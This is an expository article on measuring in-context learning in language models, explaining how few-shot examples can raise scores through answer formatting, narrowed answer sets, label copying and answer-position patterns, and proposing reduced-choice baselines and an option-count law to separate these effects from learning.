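A faulty scoring script can also make capable models look as if they need examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common scripts for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, took the last number in a reply as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as the prompt asked, and the scripts could pick up a different number. When the researchers changed the script to read the box, recent models scored at least as well without examples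 as with them.

Under the faulty script, examples helped even when Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and solutions in them with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is". It is hard to see how models could learn mathematics from such examples. Older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve with real examples after the script was corrected, so the examples seem to have helped those models with the reasoning itself.

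An answer in the right form can still be wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) measures form and accuracy separately on calendar problems, such as adding a minute just before the clocks change. The questions are open-ended, but answers must follow a strict format. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training scored 0% because it repeated the prompt. With instructions on the format and on time conventions, it scored 31.8% on computer-generated problems and 28.8% on more natural ones. The same instructions made little difference to GPT-5-nano, which already gave well-formed answers. On the generated problems, they raised Phi-4's share of well-formed answers from 74.6% to 97.8%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

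The benchmark also has a case where examples did more than fix the format of the answers. With the instructions alone, Qwen 2.5 7B got 13.2% of the more natural problems right, and 64.2% of its answers were well formed. If the rest had been well formed too, and right as often, it would have scored about 21%. With eight examples of the same type of problem added, it scored 51.8%. Qwen could well have learned from the examples, though they may also have helped it apply rules it had already learned.

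### Showing the options and scoring them

A program that compares the probabilities of the options can score each one without listing any of them in the prompt. The model then has to judge each option alone, which is sometimes impossible. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question about which item has the greatest mass, with "puppy" as one option. That answer is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they are a horse and an elephant. GPT-4o classified 31% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, as needing the other options to be answered.

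Showing all the options together raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge, and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science test. The model and questions stayed the same. Some of the gain may come from clues in the options, which an options-only test can measure.

This difference can also distort comparisons between models. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann reran both models and concluded that Meta had switched from presenting each option separately to listing them all in the prompt. With the full list for both models, the scores were 79.6% and 91.3%, so about two thirds of the apparent progress came from the switch.

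Scoring options by their probability could also underestimate a model that prefers another wording, such as "bathtub" when the option is "whirlpool bath". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measure how much this could matter by adding up the probability of all the listed answers:

M = Σ P(answer | prompt)

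The remaining probability, 1 − M, is the most that other wordings could have taken. If it is smaller than the gap between the two most likely options, those wordings cannot have changed the model's choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left, which is too little to close the gap of 0.20.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on three multiple-choice tests. With lettered options and one example in the prompt, M was close to 100% for every model, but accuracy did not always rise with M. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions, needed to see the options to do well. But OPT 30B and the small GPT-3 model curie, which were trained only to continue text, did best when M was lowest.

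On MMLU without examples, listing the options raised M from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question then raised M by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. So getting a model to choose from the list is largely a separate problem from getting it to choose correctly, and examples may solve only the first, easier problem.

### One answer for almost every question

A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 1/K on a balanced test, regardless of its ability. This can happen even to strong models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a few-shot prompt, it answered yes 98.7% of the time and got 53.9% of 154 cases right. Without examples, it answered yes 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% right. The examples caused the near-chance score here, but counting how often a model gives each answer can reveal the same problem with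 a zero-shot prompt.

Comparing label probabilities can make this problem worse. When Wang and colleagues scored the micro-gesture labels this way, the model MiMo-VL ranked "Buckle button, pulling shirt collar, adjusting tie" first for nearly every clip. Its accuracy, averaged over the labels, was 3.3%, compared with 24.5% when it wrote its answer. InternVL3.5 also scored 3.3% with label probabilities, compared with 20.3% when it wrote its answer.

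Blank calibration corrects for labels that a model finds likely whatever it sees. The program scores every label twice, once with the real video and once with the video masked, and subtracts:

corrected score = ℓ(label | video) − ℓ(label | blank)

Here ℓ is the average negative log probability per token, so the program picks the label with the lowest corrected score. The correction raised InternVL3.5's zero-shot score from 3.3% to 17.7% without changing its weights, so most of the model's apparent inability had come from the scoring method.

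Calibration doesn't always help. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applied five scoring methods to Llama 3.1 8B on the same eight zero-shot classification tests, and the average F1 ranged from 5.7 to 46.7 out of 100. Contextual calibration, which also corrects for what the model predicts without real content, scored lowest, and a normalised version of it scored highest. On a news test with four topics, contextual calibration scored 10.0, the score a model would get by always naming the same topic if all four were equally common. A tester should therefore count the answers again after any correction, and score the zero-shot and few-shot replies by the same method.

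### Ability that was already there

When a score rises because invalid replies become valid, the cause may be neither luck nor learning. With five examples in the prompt, Mistral's score on TREC rose from 6.0% to 65.1%. About 77% of the questions went from an invalid reply to a valid one, and roughly three quarters of those valid replies were right. Luck can't explain that, because guessing would get only one in six right. But Mistral had the examples when it gave those answers, so the three-way split can't show whether they also taught it something about the categories.

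With the detailed instruction, which listed the labels but gave no examples, Mistral scored 67.3%. It could evidently already sort the questions and mainly needed the list of categories. Because Mistral did not need examples to tell the right category from the wrong ones, this is not learning in the sense used here. It is still a real ability, and someone who just wants questions sorted may not care how the prompt brings it out.

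To check whether the model learned from the examples, the tester should therefore compare the few-shot score with a zero-shot score obtained using a prompt that lists the answers and a marking program that can read the replies. If these fixes raised the bird-call model's zero-shot score from 12% to 28%, nearly all of its rise to 30% would reflect ability it already had. If the score stayed at 12% with valid and varied answers, the most likely explanation for the rise would be the narrower choice among four species.

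## Finding how the examples narrow the answers

Four solved examples can raise a guesser's score in the bird-call test from 10% to 25%, leave it at 10%, or cut it to zero. The score depends on how often the right answer is among those the guesser still considers, which depends on how the tester chose the examples.

### What a narrower choice is worth

Suppose a guesser considers only r of the K possible answers and picks evenly among them. The right answer is one of those r with probability c, the coverage. When it is, the guess is right one time in r. When it isn't, the guess is always wrong. The expected score is

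c × 1/r + (1 − c) × 0 = c/r

Guessing among all K answers scores 1/K on average. Guessing among a shorter list of r answers scores c/r, where c is the probability that the list contains the right answer, so narrowing helps only if c is greater than r/K. A list of r answers drawn at random contains the right one with probability r/K, so random narrowing gains nothing, because the risk of losing the right answer cancels the benefit of a shorter list. The guesser gains only if something makes the list more likely than a random draw to contain the right answer.

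In the bird-call test K is 10 and r is 4, so c has to exceed 0.4:

| How the tester picks the four example species | c | Guesser's score (c/r) |
|---|---|---|
| The right species is always one of them | 1 | 25% |
| By similarity to the test description, which catches the right species 70% of the time | 0.7 | 17.5% |
| At random from the ten | 0.4 | 10% |
| The right species is never one of them | 0 | 0% |

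The case in the last row can happen by accident, for instance if a careful tester removes every example of the test species to avoid giving the answer away.

When the model draws its answers from the labels in the examples, the tester can find c without running the model, by counting the prompts in which the right species appears among the examples. In the invented test, it appears in all 200. Finding r is harder because it depends on how the model uses the examples.

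A model that can tell the species apart will beat c/r. If it picks the right answer with probability d when that answer is in its set, it scores c × d, so it can't score above c. With four species drawn at random, a model that could identify every bird call but named only species from its examples would score 40%. This narrowing can therefore greatly lower the score of a model that can identify the calls, even though it leaves a guesser's score unchanged.

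### Taking the labels shown for the whole list

A model may treat the labels in its examples as the only possible answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, which are trained only to continue text, ranging from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the models saw eight solved examples and then labeled a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as dog or cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

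That result alone is not very surprising, since eight "cat" answers in a row suggest that the answer is always "cat". Liu therefore replaced the labels with five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb) and ran four of the models again. The models gave those five words between 42% and 67% of the probability for the next word, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models use the labels shown as an exhaustive vocabulary. "Exhaustive" seems too strong, since at least a third of the probability went to other words. The low figure for "dog" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in a related test with four animals the right word got no more than 0.2% even without examples.

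The four-animal test is closer to the bird-call case. The labels were dog, cat, bird and fish. In one condition, Liu left dogs out of the examples and then asked about dogs. Coverage was zero, so a model that used only the three labels shown would get every question wrong.

| Model | All four labels in the examples | "Dog" missing from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 44% |
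| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 46% |

Pythia almost always answered with a label shown in the examples, and the other two models did so perhaps half the time. Each condition here had only 20 descriptions, each run under ten random seeds, so the exact percentages could be well off, but the drops are much too large to be luck. It is less clear whether strong chat models behave this way. Putting the prompt in a chat template cut the gap between cat-only and balanced examples to 18 points in an instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B, and Liu tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

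An older result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* supports the same conclusion. Using random English words as labels greatly reduced performance only for models that predict the answer from the question. "Channel" models lost at most 2 points. They calculate how well each label predicts the question, so they never have to produce a label, and a list of possible labels helps them less.

Since confinement is often partial, the c/r formula needs an extra term. If a guesser names one of the r answers shown a share s of the time, and one of the other K − r answers the rest of the time, it scores

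s × c/r + (1 − s) × (1 − c)/(K − r)

In the bird-call test c is 1, so the second term disappears. If 80% of the model's answers were species from its examples, a guesser that did the same would average 20%, or 40 right answers out of 200. The observed 60 would then be more than three standard deviations above guessing, which would be much stronger evidence of learning than the same score is against a baseline of 25%. With four species drawn at random, both fractions equal one tenth, so the guesser scores 10% whatever s is.

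Some few-shot tests narrow the answers by design. In each round, called an episode, a program draws a few classes from a large pool, shows the model examples of each and tests it on one of them. With five classes drawn from a pool of 100, coverage is always 1 and chance is 20%. Comparing few-shot with zero-shot accuracy is fair if the zero-shot model also chooses among those five. If it has to choose among all 100, a model that only guesses would appear to improve from 1% to 20% once it saw the examples. The bird-call test is in effect a four-class episode test whose prompt still lists ten species.

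If a model's wrong answers are mostly labels from the same prompt's examples, this suggests that the examples are narrowing its answers. Accuracy should then also be much lower on any questions whose correct label is missing from the examples.

### Copying from similar examples

Testers often choose examples from a bank of solved questions by picking the ones most similar to each test question. This usually works well, partly because similar questions tend to have the same answer. Coverage is then high, and the right label may appear two or three times among four examples. The c/r formula assumes that the labels shown are all different. When they repeat, a guesser who copies the label of a random example has an expected score equal to the average share of examples with the right label. Choosing the most common label usually scores higher.

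In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) named this the copying effect. They asked two models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, to label product reviews as "great" or "terrible", and included an example identical to the test review. When that example had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated it 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. Because there were only two labels, the models were right about 26% and 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. When the label was correct, they repeated it more than 90% of the time.

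Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, found much the same in models that read both images and text. Choosing similar examples raised accuracy in image classification by 10 to 50 points, but the model did no better than a simple vote over the examples' labels, weighted by similarity. Deleting the example images or swapping them for random ones made no significant difference, but random labels lowered the scores considerably. The model can hardly have learned what the classes look like from examples without images, so the labels must have produced most of the gain.

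Those models are old, and a newer comparison is somewhat more favorable to in-context learning. In *TaskVICL*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images, on several classification tests with four examples per question. They chose examples whose images and instructions produced internal states in the model similar to those produced by the question. They also calculated the score of a majority vote over the four examples' labels, with ties going to the label of the most similar example. One of the tests used NICO++, a set of photographs with two questions about each: which of 60 objects it shows, and which of six contexts, such as grass or water, the object is in.

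| Test | Zero-shot | Examples with the right label | Majority vote | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ objects | 91.6% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| NICO++ contexts | 38.9% | 59.0% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Textures (DTD) | 67.1% | 80.3% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Aircraft | 32.3% | 64.5% | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | 37.2% | 72.2% | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Dogs | 54.4% | 76.8% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Pets | 82.5% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 95.0% |

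The third column is also the expected score of a program that copies one of the four labels at random. On the bird photographs, such a program would score nearly twice the model's zero-shot score without looking at the pictures. Voting would score higher still, and the model beat the vote by 3.1 points out of a total rise of 44.3. On NICO++ it beat the vote by only 1.4 and 1.1 points, or 15 and 12 photographs out of 1,080. Differences that small could be luck in a single test, but the model beat the vote in all seven.

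A near tie between the model and voting shows that copying from the examples would be enough to explain the model's score, but it doesn't show that the model did copy. The search that chose the examples used the model's own internal states, so the vote already draws on some of the information the model has about the test image. When a standard image-similarity search (CLIP ViT-B/32) chose the examples instead, voting averaged about 59% over the five tests other than NICO++, while the model averaged about 75% with the same examples. With these less reliable examples, the model evidently did a lot that a vote could not.

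Wang, Hu and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the labels. They kept the same bird photographs as examples but labelled them with the model's own zero-shot guesses, many of which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 37.7%, about the same as with no examples. On the 3,640 photographs that the model had misnamed without examples, accuracy was 74.9% with the correct labels and 4.6% with its own guesses. So the model was taking the species name from the examples. Finding the matching picture takes some skill and is useful whenever the bank contains the right species, but it is not evidence that the model could recognise a species missing from its prompt.

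With four random examples, the model's accuracy on the birds in CUB fell from 37.2% to 28.3%. CUB covers 200 species, so four random examples include the right one only about 2% of the time. Accuracy also fell on the textures, dogs and pets, but not on the aircraft. A partial bias towards the labels shown would lower accuracy, but four irrelevant pictures might also lower it in other ways.

A tester should suspect copying when the gain appears only with similar examples, and when accuracy on each question closely follows how many of its examples have the right label. Computing the vote and reporting it beside the model's score takes almost no effort.

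### Striking out answers that are already used

In a matching exercise, each answer belongs to exactly one question. A student who has seen some of the pairs can cross out their answers and choose among the rest. If there are K answers and the examples use up m of them, the right answer must be one of the remaining K − m. Coverage is 1 and r is K − m, so a guesser scores

1/(K − m)

With K = 5 recordings to match to five birds, and m = 3 pairs already solved in the prompt, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/2, compared with 1/5 without examples. The guesser never listens to a recording, but its score rises with every added example, from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%. On a chart, that would look just like a model learning faster and faster.

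If answers can repeat freely, crossing out the used ones doesn't help. The right answer would be among the two left with probability 2/5, so c/r is again (2/5)/2 = 1/5. A balanced answer key lies between these cases. Suppose a pool of 200 bird-call descriptions has 20 for each of ten species, and the tester takes four examples of different species from it. Each of the other six species is then right for 20 of the remaining 196 descriptions, so a guesser who names one of them scores 10.2% instead of 10%.

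Mathematicians know this problem from card guessing. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*, describe a shuffled deck of n different cards, which a player guesses one at a time. If the dealer shows each card after the guess, the player can always name a card that is still in the deck. The chance of being right is 1/n for the first card, 1/(n − 1) for the second, and so on up to certainty for the last, so the expected number of right guesses is

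1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For five cards this is 2.28, compared with exactly 1 if the dealer shows nothing.

Researchers tested people for extrasensory perception with a deck of 25 cards, five for each of five symbols. Guessing without feedback gets 5 right on average. A player who is shown each card after guessing it, and always names the symbol with the most copies left, can expect to get 8.65 right. A player who is told only "right" or "wrong" after each guess can still expect 6.65. Diaconis and colleagues report that the best long-term subjects never scored above 6.63, so careful use of feedback could account for their results.

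The advantage becomes relatively small when each answer occurs many times. For n kinds of card with m copies each, Ottolini and Steinerberger (2022), in *Guessing cards with complete feedback*, proved that when m is large enough the best player expects about

m + (π/√2) × √(m ln n)

right guesses. Always naming the same card gets m right, so the extra part grows only with the square root of m.

There seems to be no published case of a language model scoring higher because separate solved examples had used up the answers. The closest case is the fruit-grid puzzle of Matsutani and colleagues, but there the used-up answers are part of the test puzzle itself, and the solved puzzles seem only to have prompted the models to eliminate those answers. The effect could still easily occur in an ordinary test, for instance if a tester puts several matching questions in one prompt, or runs a whole test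 in one conversation and shows the right answer after each reply.

The warning sign that examples are narrowing the answers is that the model gives the answers shown in them less often than it did without the examples. Copying has the opposite effect, and a model that copied labels in a matching exercise would get every question wrong.

### Examples that reveal a pattern in the answer key

Examples can also reveal the position of the right answer, regardless of its content. If the right option comes last in every example and every test question, a guesser who notices this can always pick the last option. The effective answer set then has one member and its coverage is 1, so the expected score is 100%.

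Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, measured how well models exploit such a pattern. Their NonsenseQA test has 1,000 questions, each made of 5 to 20 random words, with four options that are also random words. The "right" option is chosen at random, so knowledge can't help a model find it. They ran 13 open models with five solved examples in the prompt and the options labelled A to D. They then put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the test question, always A in one run, always B in another, and so on.

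GPT-OSS 20B and Nemotron-Cascade 8B averaged above 95%, and no model averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS's written reasoning mentioned the examples' answers. Qwen3 8B averaged 67% without mentioning them. Gemma 3 27B was much worse at using the pattern and averaged 44%.

No strategy can expect to score more than 25% on nonsense if the right positions are random and independent in the examples and the test questions, so these scores do not mean that models get 95% under ordinary conditions. Nowak and colleagues state that all the models scored about 25% with the original, unmoved order, but the column for that condition in their detailed table gives scores of 34.4% to 99.4%. The figure of 25% is much more believable, because even the lowest score in the column is nearly seven standard errors above 25%, which rules out a properly random order. The column probably holds one of the moved runs by mistake,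 since the table's averages work out only if there were four runs in total, one for each position.

The pattern helps less when the model knows the subject. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, Nowak and colleagues changed the position of the right answer either in both the examples and the test question or in the test question alone. All 13 models scored higher on average when the positions matched, but the median difference was only 2.7 points. The largest was 19.5 points, for a small DeepSeek-R1 model that scored 64.2% with the pattern and 44.7% without it. A model that already gets most questions right gains little from a hint about positions, so the pattern is most likely to inflate scores on tests where the zero-shot score is near chance.

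Nowak and colleagues propose a different format to make such patterns harder to use. Every option gets the same label, a dash, and the model must write out the full text of its answer. A small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers to measure similarity, then matches the reply to the closest option. In the one case they timed, this took about 3% longer than the usual format. On five real benchmarks, they found that it cut the variance between runs with the right answer in different positions to about a third, on average across models and tests.

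According to the plain-language summary of *ABCD*, most of the models that had scored 95% on nonsense fell back to roughly 25% in this format. The averages in the detailed results are higher, at 54% and 49% for the two models that had averaged above 95%, and between 27% and 38% for the other 11. This is a large improvement, but a model can still copy "the first one" without needing a letter, because the options appear in order on the page.

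A simpler precaution is to shuffle the options separately in every example and every test question. The right option's position in the examples then carries no information about its position in the test question. Shuffling won't help if the right option stands out in some other way, such as by always being the longest, because the examples could reveal that pattern just as easily.

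## Building a reduced-choice baseline

A guesser who picks among the four species in a prompt's examples would get about 50 of the 200 bird-call descriptions right. That standard may be too low for a model that knows a little about birds, because having only four species to choose from can also make its limited knowledge more useful. A reduced-choice baseline uses the model's own score instead of the guesser's. The tester removes the examples, lists only those four species as possible answers, and counts how many questions the model gets right.

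### Running the model on a shorter list

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each test question, write down which answers its examples leave open. If the model tends to repeat labels from its examples, these are the labels in the examples. If each answer can be right only once, as in a matching exercise, they are the answers that the examples haven't used.
2. Take the examples out of the prompt and list only the answers from step 1.
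3. Keep everything else the same, including the wording, the order of the remaining answers, the model's settings and the marking program.
4. Mark every question, and count it as wrong if the right answer is no longer on its list.

Step 4 makes no difference in the bird-call test, where the right species is always in the examples. If the four species are drawn at random instead, coverage is only 40%. If the model gets 27% right when the right species is on the list, the baseline is then 0.4 × 27% = 10.8%. Putting the right species back on the lists that lack it would make the baseline far too high. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which a program removes unlikely options and asks the model again. One of its measures is accuracy on questions where the right answer remained, which a tester would have to multiply by the coverage to get a baseline.

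The order of the answers is easy to get wrong. If a tester types the right species first and then adds three others, a model that tends to pick the first name on a list will score too high. Deleting six wrong species from the full list of ten is safer.

Removing options takes more care when they are lettered. If the tester deletes A and C from a list of four, the other two can keep the odd-looking labels B and D, or become A and B, which may favor a model that tends to answer A. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) proposes a way to separate such effects when adding options to a question. In one condition, the new options follow the old ones, which keep their letters. In another, the new options are mixed in among the old ones, which stay in the same order but change letters. The problem doesn't arise for the bird-call model, because it writes out the name of a species.

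### The two-by-two design

The baseline is most useful as part of a set of four runs, with and without examples, and with the full and the reduced list. In the bird-call test, the numbers of right answers out of 200 are:

| | Ten species listed | Four species listed |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 24 (12%) | 54 (27%) |
| Four examples | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |

On the 200 questions, shortening the list of answer choices without giving examples adds 30 right answers, or 15 percentage points. Adding the examples to the short list brings 6 more, or 3 points. So 15 of the 18 points come from narrowing the choices. The other 3 could reflect learning from the examples, but a difference of 6 questions could easily be luck.

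A gain counts as learning here only if the answer set stays the same, and the set is fixed only in the column with four species. With ten species listed, the examples can change which ones the model considers. The 18 points that the examples add to the ten-species score may therefore not all come from learning, even though shortening the list afterwards adds nothing.

The run with both examples and a short list tests whether the examples had already limited the model to four species. If they had, deleting the other six from the list should change nothing, and the score did stay at 60. Suppose this run had produced 90 right answers instead. With ten species listed, the model must then still have been wrongly choosing some of the six that the examples don't show. The examples would also have taught it much more than the original comparison suggests, since they would have raised its score from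 54 to 90 when only the same four species were listed.

As with any zero-shot score, both runs without examples need valid replies that the marking program can read.

### Predicting the baseline from the full list

When nobody can run the baseline, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model or a paper gives only final scores, a reader can still estimate it from the zero-shot score with the full list of answers.

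Under the know-or-guess assumption, a model that scores 12% with ten species can answer 2.2% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four species, a quarter of those guesses would be right, for an estimated score of 26.7%.

Another estimate assumes that the model has a slight preference for the right answer on every question. Give the right answer a weight of s and each of the K − 1 wrong answers a weight of 1, and suppose the model picks each answer in proportion to its weight. Its accuracy is

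p = s / (s + K − 1)

For p = 0.12 and K = 10, s is 1.23, so the right species is 1.23 times as likely to be chosen as any particular wrong one. With K = 4 this gives 1.23/4.23, or 29.0%. The rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. It also assumes that deleting some answers leaves the odds between the others unchanged, which is not quite true of real models.

The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p). Under this rule they equal s/(K − 1), so

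log(p/(1 − p)) = log s − log(K − 1)

On a graph of log-odds against log(K − 1), accuracy therefore falls along a straight line with a slope of 1. (The slope is strictly −1, but it is simpler to give its size.)

The baseline must lie between 26.7% and 29.0% if the wrong answers are equally strong and the model never does worse than guessing on any question. When the list shrinks from ten answers to four, the equal-rivals rule turns an accuracy of p on a question into 3p/(1 + 2p). This curve flattens as p rises, so a mix of easy and hard questions gains less on average than a uniform set with the same starting score. The equal-rivals estimate is therefore the upper bound, since it treats every question as equally hard. The gain is smallest when every question is either certain or a pure guess, which makes the know-or-guess estimate the lower bound, and real tests are somewhere between these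 two extremes.

That is 53 to 58 correct answers, a range that includes the 54 in the bird-call test. From the estimates alone, a reader would conclude that learning explains 1 to 3.3 of the 18 points.

### The option-count law

Real wrong answers are rarely equally strong, so the slope may differ from 1. The more general law is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − c × log(K − 1)

with a and c fitted to the model's scores. *Rigel-Ladon*, a November 2026 study by Khan and colleagues at Intel, tests this law on Laya, a small model that reads a text, a question and a list of options in one pass and gives each option a probability. For each question the researchers shuffled the wrong options and took the first K − 1, so that every longer list contained the shorter ones. Without such nested sets, a change in accuracy could come from a fresh draw of wrong options instead of from their number.

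The slope c was between 0.68 and 0.88 for two versions of Laya on each of four pools of labels. It is probably below 1 because a few easily confused options cause most of the errors, so ten wrong options are less than ten times as harmful as one. A mix of easy and hard questions would also flatten the slope.

The law predicted accuracy well on three of the pools. When fitted on lists of up to 6 options, it was off by an average of 0.6 points for 7 to 12 options, compared with 3.1 points when the slope was fixed at 1. On a pool of 24 labels, it was off by 1.2 points for 16 to 24 options, compared with 7.3 points with the fixed slope. The researchers also took the slope c from questions about support tickets, measured only the two-option accuracy on questions about personnel requests, and predicted the accuracy for longer lists of personnel options to within 0.7 points.

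The law failed on a pool of 35 labels that mixed five kinds of question. For lists of more than 12 options, its average error was 5 points for one version of Laya and 11 for the other. The fit used only two list lengths, but borrowing a slope didn't fully correct the errors. With all 35 options, the law with the borrowed slope predicted scores of 64% and 45% for the two versions, and the measured scores were 54% and 42%.

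These slopes come from one family of small models and from texts that a language model wrote and labeled, so they may not hold elsewhere. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) reports scores that suggest they don't. Five language models had to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. Every list length used the same 30 misspelled sentences, each with 1,000 random sets of correct sentences. With wrong options of every difficulty, the scores at 4 and 100 options imply slopes from about 0.5 for A.X-4.0 to 1.1 for HyperCLOVAX-Think. Position also affected the answers, since HyperCLOVAX-Think chose 71% of them from the first 20 of the 100 sentences.

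Longer lists also make prompts longer, which could itself lower accuracy. Lee and Son checked this by adding irrelevant text in eight ways. With 100 options, the choice of padding changed accuracy by at most 14 points for the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, but by up to 47 points for HyperCLOVAX-Think. Prompt length should matter little when a tester deletes only six bird names.

When a model's zero-shot score is near chance, a slope of 1 is a better choice than a borrowed slope. A pure guesser has odds of 1/(K − 1) of being right, so its slope is 1 whatever the subject. Applying a slope of 0.8 to the bird-call test multiplies the zero-shot odds of 0.136 by (9/3)^0.8, or 2.41, and predicts an accuracy of 24.7% with four species. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, although the model started slightly above chance. Laya got between 74% and 93% right in the two pools of twelve labels,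 so its slopes come from a model that is usually right.

### Checking the estimates on published scores

Two studies have removed one wrong option from five-option questions, which makes it possible to check both estimates. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, ran three small models on 1,000 questions from CommonsenseQA. They always deleted the last option, or the one before it if the last was right. Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025), in *SinhalaMMLU*, deleted a random wrong option from questions in Sri Lankan A-level exams. The table compares the measured four-option scores with the estimates from the five-option ones:

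| Test and model | Five options | Know-or-guess | Equal rivals | Four options, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Gemma 2 9B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 78.3% | 81.6% | 78.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4% | 84.4% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| SinhalaMMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.1% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| SinhalaMMLU, GPT-4o | 56.7% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 62.2% |
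| SinhalaMMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B | 35.7% | 39.7% | 42.6% | 41.0% |
| SinhalaMMLU, Claude 3 Haiku | 34.2% | 38.3% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| SinhalaMMLU, Qwen 2.5 32B | 30.8% | 35.1% | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| SinhalaMMLU, Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 26.8% |

Six of the nine measured scores lie between the two estimates, and the other three fall outside that range by less than half a point. Neither estimate is clearly better. On the same questions, the equal-rivals estimate almost exactly matches Gemma's score, while the know-or-guess estimate almost exactly matches Llama 3 8B's. Llama may have seldom chosen the last option, which would explain why deleting it helped little.

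These models are weak by present standards, and cutting five options to four is a small change. The paper also reports a gain of 6.74 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, but the two scores it gives for that model differ by only 5.23. Still, the results support using both estimates as a range when the deleted options are ordinary. The range is narrowest near chance, where the two rules agree.

### Which wrong answers to leave out

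The two estimates depend only on the number of options, but accuracy can depend much more on which wrong options remain. Song and Park also replaced all the wrong options with city names, which raised their three models' average accuracy on MMLU from 60.2% to 98.6%, though each question still had four options.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, made a more realistic comparison. They asked GPT-4o to classify 625 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes:

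| Options offered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right class and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The right class and three with similar names | 95.9% |
| The right class and three that another image model tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

Based on the score with all 1,000 classes, know-or-guess predicts 81.0% for four options and equal rivals predicts 99.9%. The drop corresponds to a slope of about 0.77 with random wrong options, which is within the range found for Laya, but only 0.2 with the most confusable wrong options. These slopes are rough, partly because about 4% of GPT-4o's answers with the full list were not on the list and were counted as wrong.

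Options chosen for their similar names were less reliably difficult than options taken from another model's mistakes. The classes with names closest to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to tell apart from a lens cap in a photograph. Bird species with similar names may also have quite different calls.

A reduced-choice baseline keeps only the answers that appear in the prompt's examples. If those are the right species and three others chosen at random, the baseline should use the same four. If the tester chose examples that resemble the test description, the four species probably have similar descriptions, and the short list will be harder for the model than a random one. Using a random list instead would make the baseline too high and could hide real learning. A reader who doesn't know which examples went with which question could draw several random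 lists and several lists of similar species, and report the range of scores.

Deleting wrong options is also safer than adding them, because a new option may be correct. Kisel and colleagues relabeled their photographs and made sure that no wrong option was one of the new labels. Bayram added five options from other questions to each five-option question in a Turkish test, without such a check. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on 981 questions fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. Of the 115 questions it newly got wrong, it chose an added option on 102.

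Much of the lost accuracy came from questions that ask which option does not belong to a group. An unrelated option from another question often doesn't belong to the group either. A keyword search flagged 250 such negative questions. Accuracy on them fell from 88.4% to 64.0%, while the equal-rivals rule predicts 77.2%. On the other 731 questions it fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, close to the predicted 90.4%. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 questions from the full test. One recorded 47 questions with more than one defensible answer, and the other recorded 31. Song and Park's city names caused the same problem, since Paris is a correct answer to "Which of these is not part of an atom?"

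### When the number of options hardly matters

Some models do about as well with many answer options as with few. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave five models 300 school maths problems with either 5 or 11 options, the last of which was always "Something else". When the right answer was equally common in every position, GPT-4o got 89.5% right with 5 options and 90.7% with 11. Removing options makes little difference if a model calculates the answer first and then looks for it on the list.

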